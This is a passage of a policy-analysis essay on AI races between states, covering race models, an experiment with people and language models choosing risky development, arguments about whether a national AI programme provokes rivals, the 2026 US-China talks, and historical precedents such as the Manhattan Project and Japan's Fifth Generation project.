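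When capabilities are public knowledge, rivals that are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks, but rivals that are close together cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, so public knowledge then makes the race safer than secrecy does, but the second can be stronger when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became more dangerous than secrecy once *m* was above about 6.

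Decisiveness is probably low early in a race, when nobody knows which research will work, and high near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. Sarah Kreps's argument for transparency during the long period before AGI applies well to the early stage. If state direction makes AI programmes more secret, it would tend to increase the danger early in the race and might reduce it near the end. Openness about a wide gap could also make a bargain possible, such as the pact Stafford and Trager propose, in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard leaves the race.

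Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A state that would be very careful when racing a similar rival is less careful when its rival is less concerned about disaster.

### Putting people and language models in the race

All these models assume that the racers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do. It recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more within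 the round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

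Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe would get 68 each before any setback. Setbacks would reduce the 68 points to an average of 61 in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Two players who always chose Unsafe would therefore do slightly better than two who always chose Safe in the 10 per cent group, but much worse in the other two.

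From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their taste for gambling would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

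The 10 per cent group was added later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices may therefore partly reflect who took part. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that account for participants' backgrounds.

The clearest pattern, which came from unplanned analyses, was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it seems to reverse when the participant's own last choice was Unsafe.

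In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Several were small, cheap models rather than frontier ones. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
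| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. Humans produced all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent, so it responded to the payoffs much more sharply than people did.

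The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Describing the company's executive as risk-loving rather than very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Some models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

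Danger did not rise steadily with the number of players, although it does in Armstrong's formula. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence for or against the formula.

The most useful finding for governments is that people tended to match each other's risks. If officials react similarly, one state's carelessness could spread to another even when neither likes taking risks. However, the experiment cannot show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival. To test that, Fernández Domingos and Han would also have needed participants who developed the technology without a rival.

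The percentages can't be used to estimate how often governments would cut corners. Participants had two minutes to decide and could not talk to their opponents. Governments have expert staff, months to think and diplomats who can negotiate, which might make them more careful. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, while a government that builds dangerous AI puts other countries at risk too, and may care less about their losses than about its own. Participants also did not fear conquest by the winner. The language models are even less like governments, since one sentence in a prompt could make a cautious player reckless.

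### One winner and one mind per state

Most of the models assume the race has a single winner. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume exactly one country develops AGI. That assumption makes sense if the first powerful AI would let its owner stop everyone else. If several labs reach similar abilities within months of each other, second place may be worth nearly as much as first. That would lower what Armstrong calls enmity, and the leader could take more safety precautions. South Korea's plan to finish slightly behind the leaders makes sense only if a country can do well without winning.

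In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment of a race, from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly above the safe level, but both race if they are far above it. Even safety research that moves almost as fast as AI itself does not remove this danger. A government that hopes its labs will restrain themselves therefore has a better chance if it acts before they are far past the safe level. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find in a model of this kind that hidden capabilities make a slower pace difficult to sustain.

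Another common assumption is that more safety always means slower development, usually at a fixed rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models customers who pay for safety. They are businesses that build products on an AI provider's system and bear costs when it fails, so the provider can charge them more for a safer system. Competition among these businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

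Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but it gains little from one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. So the trade-off probably varies with the kind of danger. A military buyer could change it in either direction. The Pentagon has good reason to pay for reliability, yet it pressed Anthropic to drop limits that the company defended partly on safety grounds.

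The models of races between countries also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their firms' choices and can always speed up by diverting resources from reducing risk. But in 2026 the American government banned Anthropic's models while its own National Security Agency was reportedly deploying one, and Chinese provinces back rival labs against each other. A lab, a defence ministry and a president may each put a different value on losing to a foreign rival, so no single level of enmity in the formula can represent them all. The more directly a state controls its labs, the better the assumption fits, and the more the state's own fear of losing determines how careful the labs are.

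Armstrong's teams, Jensen's developers and Emery-Xu's states are all racing from the start. None can decide to stay out, and none joins because another has started. This is the models' most serious gap for judging state direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge it and point out that most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. The models can help predict whether a subsidy would make an existing race more dangerous, but not whether it would start one.

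## The argument that a national AI programme provokes a race

Formal models of AI races mostly begin with the race already under way, so the claim that a national programme would start one rests on arguments about how a rival government would think and what it could do. Three works make these arguments at length. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage an American superintelligence project before it could finish. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that American talk of a race could push China into one it does not yet seem to have joined.

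The three works differ in detail but need roughly the same five premises:

1. The rival notices the programme.
2. The rival reads it as a threat.
3. The rival is able to respond.
4. It responds by racing or by sabotage, not by bargaining.
5. The outcome is worse than it would have been without the programme.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. That is still a large risk when the rival has nuclear weapons, but one weak premise would lower it considerably.

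These writers have in mind a large, centralised programme. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, staffed by top researchers and supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act, whose declared goal is superintelligence. In 2026 the US government directed companies through contracts, tests and threats, and nothing it did looked much like that compound. The argument's premises fit this kind of direction less well than they fit a centralised programme.

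### Would the rival notice?

A compound of that size would be very hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would spot it easily and expect many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival could monitor electricity use, construction, supply chains and what researchers are doing.

Secrecy might not help even if it were possible. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States. If foreign spies can get into the project, they can steal its research and their country can keep up easily. If they can't, their government loses its easiest way of keeping up and has more reason to attack.

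Government direction of AI development is harder to see when it happens through contracts, because the government may not build anything new. China would have to guess how much of a large American cloud company's computing power was used for Pentagon work, and could mistake a commercial data centre for a secret state project.

A rival would almost certainly notice an AI compound in the desert. It might notice less visible government direction of private companies late or only in part, although American officials announce much of it themselves.

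### Would it look like a threat?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would feel threatened by a national project to build superintelligence whether the project failed or succeeded. If the country lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, other countries would be at its mercy.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a government that sees things this way must expect superintelligence to give its first owner a *decisive military advantage*, one large enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. That would require a sudden leap in ability, because other states could match a gradual improvement or step in to stop it. It would also require a way around nuclear deterrence. Chinese strategists use the term "asymmetric strategic stability" for a balance that relies on both sides remaining vulnerable, so a project that seemed likely to end American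 vulnerability would threaten the basis of China's security.

Some supporters of an American lead have promised something close to this. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An official in Beijing could reasonably find that alarming.

Each side can also mistake the other's research institutes and contracts for a single national plan. The Special Competitive Studies Project is a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, one of the three authors who warn against a superintelligence project. In an early 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the think tank counted at least two Chinese national programmes openly aiming to achieve AGI. It described the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as focusing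 on fundamental research and training talent, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as emphasising safe and controllable systems, cognitive science and neuroscience, without mentioning the military in either description.

The think tank responded to these two institutes by proposing several American "moonshots" modelled on the Manhattan Project. One would put an AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, with a general in charge. The Pentagon also goes beyond the evidence when it treats military-civil fusion as proof that China's commercial AI community steadily supports the army.

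A Chinese analyst who judged America by the same standard would find more evidence. American labs have put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, the Genesis Mission includes nuclear weapons sites, and the director of national intelligence leads the federal task force on AI. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said after the November 2026 summit between Trump and Xi that it would not change America's choice to engage in strategic competition with China. His comment, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, was about American policy in general, especially on chips, and not about the labs' contracts. But someone who already holds that view is unlikely to interpret an ambiguous contract charitably.

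Rendall and colleagues think a race would be very dangerous, but they raise a serious doubt about whether a national AI programme would provoke one. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't panic when a rival tries to build it. James Fearon's scepticism about AI defeating nuclear deterrence supports the same doubt.

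The argument has been partly tested, because the proposal for a Manhattan Project-like programme has been public since November 2024. If the proposal alone had badly frightened Beijing, some sign of that might have appeared by now. China's published plans still concentrate on spreading AI through the economy, and its October 2026 guidelines warn officials against rushing into high-tech sectors. This is weak evidence against the argument, because Congress never funded the programme and a frightened government may not say so publicly.

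A programme's stated purpose probably matters more than its budget in provoking a race. A government that announced a plan for permanent dominance would alarm any rival that believed the plan could succeed. Paying labs to speed up materials research might not alarm a rival, unless it already assumed that the real aim was dominance.

### Is China close enough to respond?

Estimates of the American lead over China depend heavily on what they measure:

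| What is compared | Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall progress in AI | US ahead by one to two years | September 2026 | Trump's statement, with no method given |
| Time to match a particular model | China about seven months behind | December 2024 | Time from GPT-4o's release to DeepSeek's V3, which reportedly outperformed it |
| Chips | China "many years behind" | November 2026 | Judgement of the US treasury secretary |
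| Private investment in AI | US almost nine times as much | 2023 | Stanford University's AI Index |
| Electricity generation | China about twice as much | 2022 | International Energy Agency figures |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He also said that some people put the lead at two years. He was explaining why he did not want to share technology with China, so his estimate is better read as a political claim than as a measurement.

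The seven-month figure has a clearer method but is nearly two years old. It also compares V3 with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best when V3 appeared, so the gap at the frontier was probably larger. Such comparisons cover only released models, so a lab that keeps its strongest system to itself can be further ahead than its products suggest. Developers can also tune a model to do well on the tests outsiders use.

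Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave his view of Chinese chips while defending American export limits in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A country could match an American model within months and still be able to run far fewer copies of it.

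China could respond to an American programme even on the estimates least favourable to it. It has the electricity, and its labs already compete with American ones. It was also preparing to spend about $295 billion on data centres before any American AGI programme existed. It can apply pressure outside AI too. NDTV reports that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November 2026, and that its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against new American chip limits.

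How China might respond depends on how far it is behind the United States. A country that is a few months behind can hope to win, so it has good reason to race, while one that is years behind has less hope of catching up and more reason to steal the leader's model or damage the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman use this against supporters of a national project. They argue that China might hold back from attacking if it thought it could win, but the race would then be too close for the United States to spend time on safety. A lead large enough to provide that time would also make an attack tempting.

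This premise is sound for China. Where the concern is sabotage, it also applies to countries that could never win the race, such as Russia, which is far behind the frontier in AI but has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect two national projects to hold back rather than race to the finish, because each side will know that the other can wreck its project. They call the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. In their view, MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

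A state that feared a rival's project could take increasingly severe steps:

- Spies read the developers' messages and study their facilities.
- Hackers or bribed insiders secretly damage the training process so that the finished model performs badly.
- Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
- Armed forces bomb data centres or power plants.
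- The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defending a data centre is close to hopeless. No one can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. A rival could also sabotage the site during the years of construction.

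They want governments to make this standoff safer. Each side would explain in advance which actions would trigger which response, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Governments would put data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and pariah states. They would also let rivals inspect enough to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing secrets.

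The proposal has drawn much criticism. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who examined what would have to change for deterrence to hold. Rendall and colleagues are themselves unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over activity that looks harmless.

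Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before the danger is visible, when a project crosses a line that no government has defined. Sabotage may also only delay a project, in which case the attacker has to succeed repeatedly.

Covert sabotage also fails to deter a rival if its engineers mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues count this possible confusion as an advantage, which they attribute to the unpredictability of training runs. But the engineers will repair the fault and carry on, and although the attack will have slowed their work, their government will not learn that another country objects to the project.

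Leaders might still take the risk in an emergency. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to attack if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, called an *intelligence explosion*. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. A race would make any crisis there more dangerous.

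American planners have at least considered sabotage. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States. Quiet sabotage of a national project therefore seems quite likely. A stable standoff, in which both sides understand the threat and hold back, would be much harder to achieve, and no government has publicly adopted the rules this would require.

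### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Whether an American programme would provoke China to race depends partly on what China already wants from AI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others, particularly in the technology industry, may gain from exaggerating the threat.

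Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Both also worked on the paper with Rendall, so this is not independent support. The targets of AI Plus are better evidence, since they measure how widely China uses AI rather than how advanced its models are.

Some evidence, however, suggests that China is competing to lead in AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites Xi's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and analysts' estimates that Beijing has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Spreading AI through the economy also requires many of the same resources as racing to the frontier. For example, a data centre built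 to run factory software can later be used to train a frontier model.

China's response to American chips is just as ambiguous. The H200 is the most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell to China under licence, and Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of them. A country in a hurry might be expected to buy as many as it could. Bessent says China is trying to build up its own chip industry, which could mean that it doesn't feel rushed or that it is preparing for a longer contest.

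American leaders use the language of racing much more openly. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the head of his AI task force has spoken of the risk of not being first. In January 2026 the Pentagon began demanding AI for any lawful military use. American actions have been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. Washington then tightened them in November 2026.

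On the public evidence, China seems to be competing hard in AI rather than running a crash programme for superintelligence. That strengthens the argument against an American crash programme, because it could still provoke China into starting its own. It also means that nobody has seen how Beijing would react to an American programme.

### Racing or bargaining?

Katzke and Futerman think governments that understood the dangers would prefer an agreement to a race. They describe the choice as a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. The two-country game in which neither government wants to go first has the same structure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

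In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Even a lone racer does badly, because it may start a war, lose control of its AI or ruin its own political system.

These numbers make it possible to work out how much trust is needed. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p*, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

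10*p* > 1 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/9.

A country should therefore hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. But this result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, the country needs to be about 58 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. Leaders who think that losing means permanent subjection would set the value much lower still, and might never be confident enough to hold back.

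Katzke and Futerman propose verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its promise. They think superintelligence projects are well suited to verification because they expect them to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, which casts doubt on that expectation. The two views may be compatible if a superintelligence project needs far more computing power than anything else, but inspectors would have a much harder job if a government directed ordinary labs.

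Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary agreements. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. They think a treaty would need to be backed by the threat of force.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News reports that Trump nevertheless refused to slow American development, telling reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes."

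Bessent set out the aims of the new talks on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings between their systems. They would also have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

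The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI.

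Trump went further the next day and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. He also worried aloud that the technology "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

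The agreement on military decisions is almost as vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major and what a human must do to be involved. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice might technically satisfy the rule.

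These talks do not limit how fast either country may develop AI or how powerful its models may be. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy. A channel for reporting incidents could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods could help both avoid accidents.

Still, the record contradicts the premise that a threatened rival will race or sabotage instead of bargaining. In 2026 the two governments competed and bargained in the same week. The premise could be true of a crash programme for superintelligence, which would frighten China far more than chip limits do. But supporters of the premise have to explain why such a programme would end talks that continued despite those limits.

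### Worse than what?

The last premise compares a world with the national programme to a world without it. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race: the country that starts it might lose, it might lead to war, and humans might lose control of AI. War might break out, for example, because each side automates military decisions and has less time to think in a crisis, or because both misjudge who is ahead. Katzke and Futerman emphasise a different danger, that a successful American project would destroy American democracy. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup.

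Both sides of the rivalry share the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of ten per cent or more if they thought the alternative was defeat.

Supporters of a national programme reply that the race exists anyway, and that a country that stays out will lose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a healthy lead would give the United States time to spend on safety at the critical moment, and that Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

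Rendall and colleagues think this plan assumes too much. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States finished its project, and then either accept American terms or yield to force without the United States suffering intolerable losses. The American government would also have to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, though they wrote before Trump talked of guardrails.

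The claim that staying out only means losing has some force, however, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the US government cares only about its own survival, it will build, because building carries the lower risk.

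The conclusion changes if the chance that China builds is below 10 per cent, in which case the United States is safer staying out. It also changes if the programme itself could provoke a war. Suppose building adds a separate 15 per cent chance of a disastrous conflict. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, so building carries a 23.5 per cent risk and staying out is slightly safer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. People who want a programme tend to think China will build superintelligence whatever America does, while opponents tend to think America's choice will affect China's.

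Hendrycks and colleagues observe that powerful corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. Without a US national programme, these companies would probably still build more capable systems, and China would still watch them. A national programme therefore does harm only to the extent that it adds to the danger from this commercial race. It could add a great deal by giving the work a military purpose, or little if Beijing already assumes that the labs serve the American state.

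A government also has options besides a crash programme and doing nothing. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on making AI safe and share what it learns, because no country gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. This work would need public money and the labs' cooperation, so it could also be a national AI programme, but it would give China much less reason to race.

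## Past programmes as tests of the argument

No state has run a crash programme for superintelligence, but governments have often directed private firms to develop a technology they feared a rival would get first. The most useful precedents are the Manhattan Project, the American missile build-up around 1960 and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Operation Warp Speed, which produced Covid vaccines, serves as a contrast. To test the five premises against each case, it helps to know what the state directed, what the firms did, what the rival was really doing and how the rival responded.

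### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved an American bomb effort in October 1941. The army set the goal, the sites, the schedule and the secrecy rules, and industrial firms did most of the building. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee. The government owned the plants and everything they produced. The project cost about $2 billion and took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

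The German effort was tiny by comparison. German army officials concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, gave the physicists enough money for laboratory research but not for factories. The Americans did not know this when they started building at Hanford in 1943. By late 1944 they had captured papers showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

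The project had other causes besides a mistaken fear of Germany. In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, which did much to persuade Roosevelt's advisers. A country at war might have wanted such a weapon even without a German rival. But many of the scientists joined because they feared Germany, and without that fear the bomb would probably have come later, though any estimate of how much later is a guess.

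The Soviet Union, then an ally, did respond to the American programme. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and Soviet spies were reporting the same. Stalin began a small programme during the war and ordered a crash effort within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. Spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied the design that Soviet scientists copied for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. The secrecy of the American programme thus helped to reveal it, and the programme provoked a race with a country it was not aimed at.

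### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned in November that the United States was falling dangerously behind. Air Force and CIA analysts soon forecast several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1960 and thousands later in the decade. The Air Force sped up its own missile programmes, in which Convair built the Atlas, Martin the Titan and Boeing the Minuteman.

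The Soviet Union had almost no such missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, recalled a secret 1961 estimate that it had exactly four, when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, still far below the forecasts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. A government can help to start a race by bluffing about its strength, even if it builds little.

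The false gap explains only part of the American build-up. Eisenhower had made the Atlas a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Kennedy's administration learned in 1961 that the United States was ahead, but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had supporters in the Air Force and Congress who did not need a Soviet lead to justify it.

Soviet leaders now faced a real gap. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to close it, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Most of the provocation argument fits this case well. The Soviets noticed the American programme, saw it as a threat and responded by building more missiles. They also bargained, but the two countries did not agree to limit intercontinental missiles until 1972, when each had more than a thousand.

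It is harder to say whether the build-up left the world worse off. The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. But missiles in underground silos were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers parked on runways, so part of the build-up probably made deterrence more stable.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent for today's AI programmes is Japan's Fifth Generation project, in which a government directed private firms to develop AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had already spent two decades organising computer makers into joint projects to catch up with IBM. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes the most admired of these projects, which developed densely packed chips between 1976 and 1980. The government paid 30 billion yen of the project's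 72 billion yen cost, and by 1980 Japanese firms led the world in making such chips. However, the firms did most of the work separately, and the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, quoted by Ray, thought they would probably have made the same advances anyway, but later.

At a conference in October 1981, Japan presented a much more ambitious plan. MITI wanted computers that could understand spoken instructions, reason like people and explain their conclusions. It chose a method called *logic programming*, in which a programmer gives the machine facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. For example, the machine can deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother if it is given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Harder problems can require an enormous number of these deductions, so MITI planned a machine with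 1,000 processors that would make many of them at once.

MITI set the goal, the method and a ten-year schedule, and the government paid the full cost. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts that cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. Work began in April 1982 at a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Eight companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent ICOT young researchers and received research contracts.

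The companies were reluctant partners, and MITI's power to decide what ICOT researched did not make them want the results. MITI had expected them to match its funding, but they contributed only staff, at the government's expense. Ray cites a finding that only the company making the hardware showed any enthusiasm. By 1992, NEC was leaving its logo off the equipment it supplied for the project's public exhibition.

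The project did have technical successes. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994), ICOT's own account, reports that on some reasoning tasks the machines' speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. One program solved open problems in algebra, and another analysed legal cases using past cases and the penal code. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), an outside assessment by a German computer scientist, also praised the gains from using many processors together.

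But the three largest machines shown in June 1992 had only 256 processors each. Uchida reports that a committee convened by MITI rated the work highly as research but thought it too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. The annual budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in the 1991 fiscal year to 1.3 billion in 1993. MITI and ICOT gave the software away, and by late 1994 more than 2,100 people had downloaded some of it. The most lasting benefit may have been training. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 New York Times report, estimates that the project taught advanced computer science to hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

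Close state direction was part of the problem. Another review, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, concludes that nobody can plan ten years of basic research as tightly as MITI tried to. According to a *Nature* article cited by Ray, other approaches looked more promising by the mid-1980s, but MITI had promised the finance ministry a 1,000-processor machine and felt bound to deliver it. The plan did not include neural networks, the method behind today's frontier models.

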